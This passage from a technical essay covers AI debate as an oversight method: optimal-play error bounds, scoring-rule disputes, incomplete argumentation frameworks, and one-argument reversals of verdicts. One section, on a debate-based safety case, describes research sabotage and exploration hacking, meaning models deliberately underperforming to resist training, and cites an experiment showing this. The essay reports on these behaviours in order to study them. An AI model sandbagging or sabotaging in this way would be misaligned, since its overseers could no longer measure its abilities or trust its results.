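The stopping rule relies on the losing debater because a judge may feel sure after D2 without having heard about the survey. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging at the end, the debate isn't working. They would also let a debater argue that the question is too hard to settle within the limit. The other side can refute this by winning within the limit.

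### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey keep optimal play but drop the assumption that the judge is right at the end. In their model, *feature debate*, one can calculate how far the winning answer is from the truth.

A world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The question is what value, also between 0 and 1, a function f takes on those features. Both debaters see the whole world and state their answers at the same time. Each debater then reveals one feature per round for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. The debaters cannot misreport a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise the lie.

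The judge starts with the correct probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them on the revealed features, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The judge's final belief is the expected value of f. A debater scores better when its own answer is closer to that belief and when its opponent's answer is further from it.

If the debaters give different answers, one tries to push the judge's belief up and the other tries to push it down. Backward induction gives the final belief if the upward debater speaks first, and an equal or higher one if that debater speaks second. When the order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those between the two beliefs. This calculation doesn't use the true value of f, so optimal play can lead to a wrong answer.

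Kovařík and Carey find several cases in which the error is zero or small:

- **Few relevant features.** If f depends on at most N features, the error is zero, since either debater can reveal all of them without help.
- **Independent evidence.** If each feature is separate evidence about a yes-or-no fact, the pieces of evidence add up on a logarithmic scale (the log-odds). Each side reveals its strongest pieces, and the error on this scale is the difference between what the two sides have left over.
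- **Details of shrinking importance.** Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. If L limits how sharply f can change, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋. For 100 rounds that is L/1024.

The leftover evidence can change the judge's belief a lot. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one side has pieces of strength 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has one piece of strength 2. After one round, the log-odds are 3 − 2 = 1, a belief of about 73%. With all the evidence, they are 7 − 2 = 5, or about 99%. A weak last piece from each side is reassuring if both sides present their strongest evidence first, because nothing stronger remains.

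Kovařík and Carey also construct questions on which short debates do badly. In the first, which is *unfair* to one side, every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether the first eight are all 1. If they are, and the debate lasts three rounds, the side arguing for yes can reveal only three of the eight, while the other side reveals irrelevant features. The judge gives the remaining five a 1 in 32 chance of all being 1, so both debaters do best by answering 1/32 when the truth is 1. With continuous features, Kovařík and Carey can make the error as large as 1 even when the debate is only one feature too short.

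Another question, whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd, produces an *unstable* debate. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's belief stays at one half until a debater reveals the last relevant feature. If 1s are rare, the judge is confident throughout but changes sides each time a debater reveals a 1.

A dishonest debater can also stall with *distracting* evidence, by revealing an unlikely problem that seems to settle the question. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. Kovařík and Carey show that a question can have many such problems, or a problem whose fix takes several turns to explain.

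A large advantage from speaking last is a warning sign. If reversing the order of speakers moves the judge's final belief by δ, at least one of the two answers under optimal play is wrong by δ/2 or more. But a debate can pass this test and still fail badly, as in the example with eight features, where the judge's final belief is 1/32 in either order.

Feature debate leaves out high-level claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can later test. Such claims kept the prime-counting debate short. Without them, Alice and Bob could only reveal whether individual numbers were prime, and N rounds would cover at most 2N numbers. Kovařík and Carey regard high-level claims as critical for making debate work.

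### Does debate need a tree of checkable subclaims?

Alice's counts form a decomposition tree in which the judge can check every step. In the discussion under his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski disagreed with Rohin Shah about whether debate needs such a tree for every question.

Shah started by assuming that every correct answer has a tree of claims in which a person can verify each claim at the bottom and each step upwards. The debaters must be able to find this tree, even if the person can't. Under these assumptions, an honest first debater always wins a recursive debate of unlimited length, because the judge can verify the claim at the bottom whichever subclaims the opponent disputes.

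Demski wanted to rely only on his assumption that every bad argument has a defeater that a person fooled by the argument will recognise once somebody explains it. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), he had already raised doubts about the judge's role. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the judge has to accept Alice's claims about huge ranges unless Bob disputes them, which makes sense only if at least one debater is honest.

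Demski also proposed a different scoring rule, under which a debater gains one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument and the other debater loses two. He argued that if the loss were only one point, a beaten debater would do better to lie than to concede, because the lie would gain a point and the debate might end before the opponent could refute it. If the debate ends right after the lie with probability p, and the opponent otherwise refutes it, the lie gains 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average. With a two-point loss, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

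Shah replied that the larger penalty could also deter an honest debater from replying. If the first debater lies, the second may concede rather than risk losing two points by refuting the lie, since the first could answer with another convincing lie. He also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone). The debaters would have nothing to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. In the bridge debate, if there were a convincing false reply to E, a convincing answer to that reply, and so on, the verdict would depend on who spoke last.

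Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps only under strange assumptions that make debate look hopeless anyway. He still preferred to assume that convincing lies exist but are harder to find than honest refutations, at least during training. He admitted that this assumption was difficult to establish and that spelling it out had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumptions imply that every correct answer has a checkable tree. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate two days before he met Socrates. The answer might be fish, but no surviving evidence would let anyone argue for it. Shah explained that by "honest answer" he had meant one whose supporting arguments eventually face no defeater, which is a narrower category than true answers.

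Demski also found a gap in Shah's proof that the honest debater wins. The proof works only if the opponent has to attack the honest debater's claims. Suppose the honest debater breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into simple steps. The opponent could ignore those steps and say that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, then defend that with another false sum, and so on without end. Shah agreed and suggested exploring both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work.

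### Turning the assumption into claims about training

Demski's fallback concerns what models learn in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches what one would have to show about that learning. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger it addresses is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

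Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its overall strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with that few errors.

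The assumption that the honest debater wins now consists of two claims. Claim 1 is that training finds good play, and claim 2 is that honesty wins under good play.

To support claim 2, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process M that produces every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on every path. Running M would take far too much computation. They would need to prove that debate gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of M, and then argue that those answers are mostly true. Agreement with the full graph doesn't guarantee truth, because M itself could be wrong if, for example, a debater used the same word in different senses on different branches and the judges at the bottom never compared them.

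Claim 2 has to hold for every approximate global equilibrium, but some zero-sum debates have equilibria that don't help the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses debaters who care only about persuading the judge and whose evidence is never conclusive. Whatever rule the judge uses, the worst equilibrium leaves the judge no more accurate than with no debate. Game theorists call an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information a *babbling equilibrium*. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every equilibrium.

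For claim 1, Buhl and colleagues would need to show that realistic models can play the equilibrium, that training has settled, and that it has settled on the right strategies. They consider *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, the main threat to the third condition. Suppose a model arguing against the bridge never tries A2. It keeps losing with A1 and its results stop changing, so training looks finished even though A2 would have won.

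One possible check is to hold the first debater fixed and train the second further. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't benefiting from arguments the second had failed to explore. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap. The risk has already appeared in experiments. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively, and the models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks.

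Training can also fail even if no model holds back. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Li and colleagues propose rules that make honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, so that less depends on training.

Even so, debaters have to learn what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this with debaters who know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one. In each round they get a new question, propose an answer, debate it and see only the judge's verdict on that debate. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn the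 judge's rule propose only a constant number of wrong answers.

The judge's errors do disproportionate damage in this model. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that the best deterministic cooperative debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge's feedback is wrong in k rounds, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes on that problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each guess, the error rate can eventually fall to the rate of bad feedback, but in debate it may stay several times higher however long training continues.

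## Verdicts that hold whatever the unexplored part contains

If the debaters play optimally, the judge can take the opponent's silence as a sign that the unseen branches contain nothing that would change the verdict. Formal argumentation offers a check that doesn't depend on how well anyone plays. The check is to list what might exist in the graph besides the known part, then work out the verdict for every combination. If the verdict is always the same, the judge can stop without knowing which combination is real.

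### Certain and uncertain parts of a graph

An *incomplete argumentation framework* is an attack graph in which some arguments and attacks are certain and others are uncertain, meaning they might not exist. A certain attack exists exactly when both of its arguments do. An uncertain attack may be missing even when both arguments exist. For example, everyone may agree that a surveyor measured a bearing by hand, but not know whether it was the bearing that the sensor monitors. *Complexity of Verification in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumeister, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to allow uncertain arguments and uncertain attacks in the same graph.

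A *completion* is an ordinary attack graph obtained by deciding whether each uncertain item exists. With n uncertain items there are at most 2ⁿ completions, and there can be fewer because an attack cannot exist without both of its arguments. Suppose that A2, D2, E and E's attack on D2 are uncertain in the bridge graph. The three arguments give 8 combinations, and the attack is possible only in the two that contain both D2 and E, so there are 10 completions instead of 16.

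An argument is *possibly accepted* if the acceptance rule accepts it in at least one completion, and *necessarily accepted* if the rule accepts it in every completion. As Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues explain in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2021), an argument that is not possibly accepted will be rejected however the uncertainty is resolved, while a necessarily accepted one will always be accepted. The completions are not assigned probabilities.

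A judge can also stop if the thesis fails in every completion. An argument is *stable* if its status is the same in all of them. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2023) defines stability separately for accepted, rejected and undecided arguments, so necessary acceptance is one kind of stability.

Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, show why someone might want to know that a position is hopeless. In their example, two agents are negotiating over three offers. The second agent's favourite offer faces three objections. The agent has a reply to one of them, but that reply also attacks the agent's second-best offer. Answering the other two objections would take two more replies, which attack each other, so the favourite offer fails in every possible continuation. An agent that knows this can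 stop defending its favourite and propose its second choice, without first damaging that choice by using the reply.

### Eight completions of the bridge graph

Suppose a judge has seen the branch about the girder (T, A1 and D1) and knows that A2 (the sensor reading for the bearing), D2 (the sensor's fault) and E (the survey by hand) might exist. The attacks are the same as before, and each exists whenever both of its arguments do.

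| Uncertain arguments that exist | Verdict on T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | accept | D1 defeats A1, the only objection |
| D2 | accept | D2 has nothing to attack |
| E | accept | E has nothing to attack |
| D2, E | accept | A2 is missing, so neither matters |
| A2, D2 | accept | D2 defeats A2 |
| A2 | reject | nothing answers A2 |
| A2, E | reject | nothing answers A2 |
| A2, D2, E | reject | E defeats D2, so A2 stands |

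The grounded rule accepts T in five completions and rejects it in three. T is possibly but not necessarily accepted, so the path verdict of "accept" after T, A1, D1 is not yet safe. Any one of the three rejecting rows is enough to show this, so the judge doesn't need to know that the last row is the real graph.

### Why checking every completion is hard

Eight completions are easy to check, but thirty uncertain arguments can give more than a billion. In the bridge graph, the judge could check only the completion that is worst for T. A2 and E can only hurt T, and D2 can only help it, so the worst completion includes A2 and E but not D2. If T survived that one, it would survive all eight. The same shortcut works whenever each uncertain argument can either only help or only hurt the argument being judged, as in a tree where every argument attacks exactly one other.

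The shortcut fails when an argument helps both sides. In the example without the bearing, there might be an argument R that the inspector's report and the repair record both belong to a different bridge. R attacks A1, which helps T, but it also attacks D1, which hurts T. D1 defeats A1 if R doesn't exist, and R defeats A1 if it does, so T is necessarily accepted.

With many such arguments, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues proved that under the grounded rule, deciding possible acceptance is NP-complete and deciding necessary acceptance is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Their proofs encode a logical formula as a graph in which the uncertain items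 set variables to true or false, so searching the completions amounts to searching the possible assignments.

Other acceptance rules can produce several acceptable sets for one graph, so the results depend on whether an argument must be in all of them or at least one. The last column covers relevance, meaning whether a particular uncertain item is worth examining. Every problem in the table is complete for the class shown.

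| Rule | Accepted in a known graph | Possibly accepted | Necessarily accepted | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | NP | coNP | NP |
| Stable, in every set | coNP | Σ₂ | coNP | Σ₂ |
| Preferred, in at least one set | NP | NP | Π₂ | Σ₂ |
| Preferred, in every set | Π₂ | Σ₃ | Π₂ | Σ₃ |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the debate game that Irving and colleagues used for their PSPACE theorem, the number in a class's name is how many alternating statements a polynomial-time judge needs from optimal debaters. The side arguing for "yes" speaks first in a Σ class, and the side arguing for "no" speaks first in a Π class. NP is Σ₁ and coNP is Π₁, so each needs only one statement.

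When the judge uses the grounded rule, an optimal opponent can therefore settle whether a verdict is safe with a single statement. If T fails in some completion, such as the one that contains only A2, the opponent names that completion and the judge computes the grounded set to confirm it. If the opponent names nothing, the judge has no short proof that T is safe. Even with a full list of what might exist, the judge must either search the completions or trust that the opponent would have found a bad one.

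Computers can often do the search in practice. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues translated these problems into logical formulas for SAT solvers, programs that look for true/false values of the variables that make a formula true. For the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, one call to the solver is enough. For harder ones, their program generates a candidate answer, looks for counterexamples and uses any it finds to narrow the search.

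### Which uncertainty to examine next

Odekerken, Borg and Bex define which uncertain items are worth examining when a verdict isn't stable. They call a finding *relevant* if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of findings that would make a chosen status stable.

In the bridge example, there are two smallest ways to make the acceptance of T safe. One is to rule out A2. The other is to confirm D2 and rule out E, since T then stands whether or not A2 exists. Making the rejection of T safe requires confirming A2 and either confirming E or ruling out D2.

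Odekerken, Borg and Bex also prove that a simpler test works. An uncertain item is relevant if the verdict depends on it for at least one way of settling all the others.

| Uncertain argument | The others when it decides the verdict | Finding that favours T | Finding that counts against T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | D2 doesn't exist | A2 doesn't exist | A2 exists |
| D2 | A2 exists, E doesn't | D2 exists | D2 doesn't exist |
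| E | A2 and D2 exist | E doesn't exist | E exists |

All three are relevant at the start, but this changes as answers come in. If someone confirms the hand survey E, D2 stops being relevant because E defeats it. If someone rules out A2, neither D2 nor E is relevant any longer.

The test also explains why relevance is NP-complete under the grounded rule. A single scenario in which a question's answer changes the verdict proves that the question matters, and the judge can check that scenario by computing two grounded sets. Proving that a question doesn't matter can require going through every scenario.

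We can stop examining items once no relevant ones are left, because then either every completion accepts T or none does. To see why, suppose that one completion accepts T and another doesn't. We can get from the first to the second by changing one uncertain item at a time. The verdict has to change at some step, and the item changed at that step is relevant. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, prove the corresponding result for sets of arguments.

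The definition doesn't specify which relevant item to examine first, and the order can matter. If A2, D2 and E each have a 50% chance of existing, starting with A2 takes 1.75 questions on average, because half the time the first answer settles the verdict. Starting with D2 or E takes 2.25 on average.

### A police system that knows when to stop asking

The Netherlands Police use these ideas in a system that takes reports of online trade fraud. According to Odekerken, Borg and Bex, hundreds of people have used it every day since its launch in September 2019. The system extracts facts from a person's description of what happened, then asks questions until further answers could not change its conclusions.

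For example, a buyer reports that an order hasn't arrived after three months but doesn't mention paying. The rule for fraud requires a payment, so there is no argument for fraud yet, and the program asks whether the buyer paid. If the buyer didn't pay, no further fact could support a finding of fraud, and the program can stop. If the buyer did pay, it asks about the web shop.

Daphne Odekerken describes the system in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023). It has 43 rules, 30 facts that it can ask about and 7 conclusions to settle. Police experts have set the order of the facts, and the system asks about the first one that is relevant to at least one conclusion. It ends the conversation when all 7 conclusions are stable.

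To save time, the system uses an approximate test for stability. The test can miss a stable conclusion but never classifies an unstable one as stable, so its errors lead to unnecessary questions rather than premature verdicts. A premature verdict is the more dangerous error, and a debate leads to one when it ends too early, as when the judge sees T, A2 and D2 but not E.

Odekerken describes three other police tools that use the same approach. One helps classify fraudulent web shops, another helps officers choose among more than 600 types of crime, and the third suggests what an officer should do next. In the web shop tool, a program reads a shop's web pages and makes some mistakes. The tool uses relevance to mark the facts whose correction could change its assessment, so that an officer can check them.

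### Facts and rules instead of ready-made arguments

The fraud system derives its arguments from facts and rules. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such systems and adds preferences between rules. The possibly missing items are now facts that someone could still learn. One new fact can create several arguments at once, and two contradictory facts can't both be added.

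In one of their examples, a web shop's address resembles that of a popular shop. Under the rules, this implies that the address is a deliberate misspelling, and so that the shop is deceptive. Nothing attacks that argument yet, so the grounded rule accepts it. But the conclusion isn't stable. If the shop were found to be registered with a trustmark company, there would be an equally strong argument that it is not deceptive, and the rule would accept neither. If the investigators learned that the address was not a misspelling, the original argument would fail.

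To make the conclusion of deception safe, the investigators must confirm at least two things: that the shop isn't registered, and that either the address is a misspelling or the prices are unrealistically low. Low prices alone would also support the conclusion, but the trustmark could still undermine it.

Odekerken and colleagues prove that stability remains coNP-complete in this setting, while relevance becomes Σ₂-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than for attack graphs. A small set of rules can generate exponentially many arguments, but an algorithm that works with sets of rules instead of listing the arguments can still compute a conclusion's current status in polynomial time. Their exact programs run fast enough on real police data to use in live conversations, and their exact stability test is about as fast as the approximate one.

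### Which findings are indispensable, and which certificates survive

A finding can be relevant to a verdict without being necessary, because other findings could lead to the same verdict. Xiong and Zhang call a finding *strongly relevant* to a status if that status can never become stable without it. They define strong relevance for sets of arguments and say that the idea also applies to single arguments.

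In the bridge example, confirming A2 is strongly relevant to rejecting T. If A2 doesn't exist, T is accepted whatever else is found, so the debater arguing against T can't win without the sensor reading. No finding is strongly relevant to accepting T, because there are two ways to make accepting it safe and either is enough on its own. In the web shop example, one can't safely conclude deception without learning that the shop isn't registered.

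Xiong and Zhang study whether a given set of arguments remains acceptable, which is a different question from whether a thesis is accepted. For example, {D1, T} is exactly the grounded set in only one of the eight completions, the one with none of the uncertain arguments. In the other completions where T is accepted, the grounded set also contains either D2 or E.

Their results for *admissible* sets are more useful for certificates. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In a graph without cycles, an admissible set that contains T is enough to prove that the grounded rule accepts T. The set {D1, T} is admissible in the four completions without A2. In the fifth completion that accepts T, the admissible set must also include D2.

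Checking a certificate against a list is much easier than checking the thesis. Baumeister, Neugebauer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set is admissible in every completion takes polynomial time. If the set's own members are certain, it is enough to check the worst case, which includes every uncertain argument outside the set and every uncertain attack on the set, but none of the set's own uncertain attacks. Xiong and Zhang showed that finding which uncertain items matter to an admissible set also takes polynomial time. For grounded sets, they showed that strong relevance takes polynomial time and that relevance is in NP, but left open whether there is a faster method for relevance.

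A verdict is safe if one certificate for it survives every completion, but it can also be safe when no single certificate does. In the example with the mixed-up bridge records, {D1, T} fails if R exists, and {R, T} is unavailable if R doesn't exist. No single certificate covers both cases, but T stands in both. A judge who relies on one certificate may therefore keep investigating after the verdict is safe.

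### What an opponent's silence adds

Suppose the judge has seen T, A1 and D1, and the opponent has nothing more to say. T still fails in three of the eight possible completions. The judge can rule out all three by relying on the honest-debater-wins assumption, because in each of them the opponent could have won by starting with A2. T is accepted in the remaining five. Without the assumption, reaching this verdict could take up to three separate investigations.

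The value of that step depends on how often an opponent with a winning line finds it. The theory of incomplete frameworks has no probabilities, but we can add some for illustration. Suppose the eight completions are equally likely, so T has a 3 in 8 chance of failing (37.5%). Suppose also that the opponent always loses when T stands, and finds the winning line with probability p when T falls. If the opponent loses, the chance that T should nevertheless have failed is:

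3(1 − p) / (5 + 3(1 − p))

If p is 0.9, the chance is about 6%. If p is 0.5, it is 23%. If the opponent never finds the winning line, it stays at 37.5%. An opponent may also lose on purpose or keep quiet for strategic reasons, which lowers p further.

Necessary acceptance does not depend on p, because it requires T to be accepted even in the completions that a good opponent would have exposed. However, it often gives no verdict. In the bridge example, a judge who required necessary acceptance could not accept T until someone had checked the bearing, however skilled the opponent was.

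A judge can combine the two approaches by using relevance to choose questions for the debaters. After T, A1, D1, the judge could ask whether anyone has evidence about the bearing. The usual rule against switching lines would stop the opponent from raising the bearing, but that rule need not apply to the judge. A specific question also makes the opponent's silence more informative, since the opponent no longer has to think of the bearing unprompted.

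### The list of what might be missing

All of this requires a list of the arguments that might exist. Mailly and Rossit assume a finite "argumentation universe" that contains every argument anyone could add, and they acknowledge that this assumption is too strong in some contexts. It is a serious problem for AI debate, because a judge who could list A2, D2 and E would hardly have been misled by T, A1, D1. The method covers every combination of the listed arguments, but an argument outside the list could still change the verdict.

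Mailly and Rossit suggest allowing uncertain attacks as well as uncertain arguments. This helps when the arguments are known but it is unclear which of them defeats which, for example because the agents' preferences are unknown. It doesn't supply an argument that nobody has thought of.

If we covered unknown arguments by adding a placeholder, an uncertain and unspecified objection, to every argument, no thesis would ever be necessarily accepted, because T would always have a possible objection that nothing answers. A list can make a verdict safe only if it rules some objections out, which takes knowledge of the subject.

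In a narrow field, people may have that knowledge. The fraud system can work with 30 facts because police experts know what usually matters in a fraud report. The system also doesn't allow attacks on the facts in its knowledge base. This keeps the list short, but it means that a conclusion can be stable and still wrong if a buyer falsely says they paid.

For an open-ended question, the debaters could supply part of the list. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues describe how to merge several agents' graphs into one, where whatever appears in every agent's graph is certain and the rest is uncertain. Each agent's graph is then one of the completions, so if a thesis is necessarily accepted in the merged graph, every agent accepts it.

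The reverse doesn't hold, which makes merging useful. Suppose both debaters know about the girder and the faulty sensor. The first also knows that the sensor's reading was over the limit. The second knows that a survey by hand gave the same figure as the sensor, but not that the figure was over the limit. The first debater accepts T because D2 defeats A2, and the second accepts it because they don't know about A2. When we merge their graphs, one completion contains A2, D2 and E, and T fails in that completion. Neither debater could have found this problem alone, and they would have missed it if they had only reported their conclusions to each other.

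The list also needs only the arguments that could reach T through a chain of attacks. Xiong and Zhang note that one can discard the rest before looking for relevant items. This shortens the list, but someone still has to recognise which arguments could reach T.

Finally, a list makes explicit what a verdict depends on. "The bridge is safe unless an argument outside this list exists" is a weaker claim than "the bridge is safe", but a critic can test it by looking for an argument that the list omits. When a judge relies on the opponent's silence, the verdict depends on a claim about what the opponent knew and could find, which a critic can hardly test from the debate transcript.

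## How one new argument can reverse a verdict

A new argument can reverse a verdict that holds against every argument listed so far. If debaters can invent arguments freely, one new argument is enough to get any thesis that doesn't attack itself accepted, and one more is enough to get it rejected again.

### Four kinds of expansion

An *expansion* of an attack graph adds arguments, attacks or both, and removes nothing. Baumann and colleagues define four special kinds. The examples below expand the full bridge graph. In that graph, the hand survey E defeats D2, so the sensor reading A2 stands and T falls.

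| Expansion | What it may add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | new arguments, with a new argument on at least one side of every new attack | a new report on the girder attacks D1, and D1 attacks it back |
| Strong | as for normal, but no old argument attacks a new one | a claim that the bearing's official limit is out of date attacks A2 |
| Weak | as for normal, but no new argument attacks an old one | someone proposes running buses over the bridge, and A2 attacks the proposal |
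| Local | only attacks between old arguments | someone notices that the repair record D1 covers the bearing too, so D1 attacks A2 |

Strong expansions are typical of debates, where speakers bring in new arguments to defeat the other side's.

Many new arguments cannot overturn an accepted thesis. In *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014) studied what happens when exactly one argument is added to a graph. The new argument *indirectly attacks* the thesis if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from it to the thesis. Under the grounded rule, an accepted thesis stays accepted unless the new argument indirectly attacks it. E is three attacks away from T, so it can overturn T, but D2 is two attacks away, so it cannot.

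Cayrol and colleagues also prove that the grounded rule always accepts a new argument that nothing attacks. In the Nixon case, the rule at first accepts neither argument. Adding an unattacked objection to the Quaker argument makes the rule accept both the objection and the Republican argument. If one of the two original arguments attacks the objection, the rule still accepts nothing.

### The one-argument theorem

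In 2010, Ringo Baumann and Gerhard Brewka posed the *enforcement* problem, which asks when someone can expand a graph so that a chosen set of arguments becomes accepted. Their main positive result concerns any conflict-free set C (one with no attacks inside it). If someone adds one argument N that attacks every argument outside C and that nothing attacks, the grounded set of the new graph consists of C and N.

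The proof takes three steps:

1. Nothing attacks N, so the grounded rule accepts it at once.
2. Any attacker of a member of C lies outside C, because C is conflict-free. N attacks that attacker, so N defends every member of C, and the rule accepts them all.
3. N attacks every argument outside C, so the rule rejects the rest.

The new grounded set attacks every argument outside it, so it is also the only stable set and the only preferred set. Baumann and colleagues extend the possibility result to ten acceptance rules in all.

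C has to be conflict-free because an expansion never removes an attack. For example, no expansion can get both T and A1 accepted. But T alone is conflict-free, so the theorem applies to it. The new argument would attack A1, D1, A2, D2 and E, which amounts to saying that everything anyone has said about the girder and the bearing is wrong. The theorem holds whether or not anyone could make such an argument convincingly.

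### What a reversal costs

T needs far fewer than five new attacks. Baumann's *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?* (2012) measures the effort of enforcing an argument as the smallest number of attacks that someone has to add or remove. Adding an argument does not by itself increase this number, because an argument with no attacks to or from it neither creates nor settles a conflict.

For expansions, which only add attacks, Baumann gives a formula. Suppose a debater wants a set C accepted. Take each conflict-free set C′ that contains C, and count the arguments that attack C′ but that C′ doesn't attack. The lowest count is the cost:

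cost(C) = min over C′ of |{b : b attacks C′, and C′ does not attack b}|

For T in the bridge graph, the main candidates are these:

| C′ | Its attackers | Attackers it leaves unanswered | Attacks to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| {T} | A1, A2 | A1, A2 | 2 |
| {T, D1} | A1, A2 | A2 | 1 |
| {T, D1, D2} | A1, A2, E | E | 1 |

The minimum number of changes to the attacks needed to get T accepted is 1. N is now the claim that the bearing's official limit is out of date and the shift is within the current one. N attacks and defeats only A2. D1 still defeats A1, so the grounded rule accepts T. Baumann proves the formula for the preferred rule and several others but not for the grounded rule. The minimum for T is also 1 under the grounded rule, since T isn't accepted to begin with and N's attack on A2 is enough to get it accepted.

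An attack on E would also work, by restoring D2. Sometimes it takes fewer attacks to target an argument further from the thesis. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a thesis faces two objections, a single reply defeats both, and another argument defeats that reply. Restoring the thesis takes two attacks on the objections, but only one on the last argument.

The opponent can undo N just as cheaply. Let M be the claim that the new limit applies to a different model of bearing:

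```
M → N → A2 → T
```

Nothing attacks M, so N is rejected, A2 is accepted again, and the rule rejects T. According to the formula, getting T accepted again takes one attack, on either M or A2. The opponent can counter that with one attack too.

Getting a thesis rejected can take far fewer new attacks than getting one accepted. One new attack, from an objection that nothing attacks, is always enough to get an accepted thesis rejected. But if a thesis faces ten unattacked objections, getting it accepted takes ten new attacks, one on each objection, although a single new argument could in principle make them all.

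Heine and Ulbricht prove in *From Acceptance to Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) that under the grounded and preferred rules, a debater can always expand the graph so that the rejected arguments are exactly a chosen set. The preferred rule may allow several acceptable positions, and at least one of them must reject exactly that set. The arguments in the set may attack each other, so a debater can get T and A1 rejected together even though they could never be accepted together. The stable rule leaves no argument undecided, so the method works there only if the arguments outside the chosen set don't attack each other.

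Heine and Ulbricht also ask whether a debater can get arguments rejected without changing which arguments are accepted. Under the grounded rule this is impossible unless those arguments are already rejected. A rejected argument needs an accepted attacker, so if the set of accepted arguments stays the same, no old argument can become rejected. A judge whose verdict on T flips from accept to reject can therefore always point to a newly accepted argument that explains the change.

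Under the preferred and stable rules, a new argument can add an acceptable position without removing the old ones. In Heine and Ulbricht's example, four people argue about climate change, and one wants to reject the claims that the change is natural and that adapting to it would be easier than preventing it. A new argument attacks both claims, and both attack it back. The old positions remain acceptable, and a new one that rejects both claims becomes acceptable too. But this doesn't give a judge who must rule one way or the other a reason to prefer the new position.

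### When new arguments cannot attack old ones

The verdict on T can switch back and forth only if new arguments can attack old ones. Weak expansions don't allow such attacks, and Baumann proves that the minimum number of changes needed to enforce a set is then either zero or infinite under the admissible, complete, preferred and stable rules.

The reason is easiest to see for admissible sets, which defend all their members. Suppose T belongs to an admissible set after a weak expansion. For each old argument that attacks T or another old member, the set must contain an argument that attacks it back. That defender must be old, because new arguments can't attack old ones. The old members therefore already formed an admissible set before the expansion. If T belonged to no admissible set before, a weak expansion can't put it in one, however many arguments it adds.

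A weak expansion adds arguments that don't attack any old ones, so under the grounded rule it leaves the status of every old argument unchanged. If a debate allowed only weak expansions, its verdicts would be final even when they were wrong. If the judge imposed this limit after T, A2 and D2, nobody could use the hand survey to attack D2, and T would stay wrongly accepted.

### The last word and the set of legitimate arguments

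Suppose new arguments can attack old ones and each debater can always produce one that nothing yet attacks. The verdict then depends only on who speaks last, because the proponent can make the rule accept T on each of its turns and the opponent can make the rule reject T on each of its own.

Irving and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't end the debate, because there is always another reply that would change the judge's mind. A limit on the number of statements does end it, but the winner then depends on where the limit is set.

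A path verdict can be final only if something limits which arguments count. Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, makes that limit explicit with a *universal argumentation framework*, a graph of all the arguments and attacks anyone may use. In his *expansion game*, the opponent starts by adding arguments that lower the status of the thesis. The proponent must then restore it to at least its original level, and the players continue to alternate in this way. The player who makes the last move wins.

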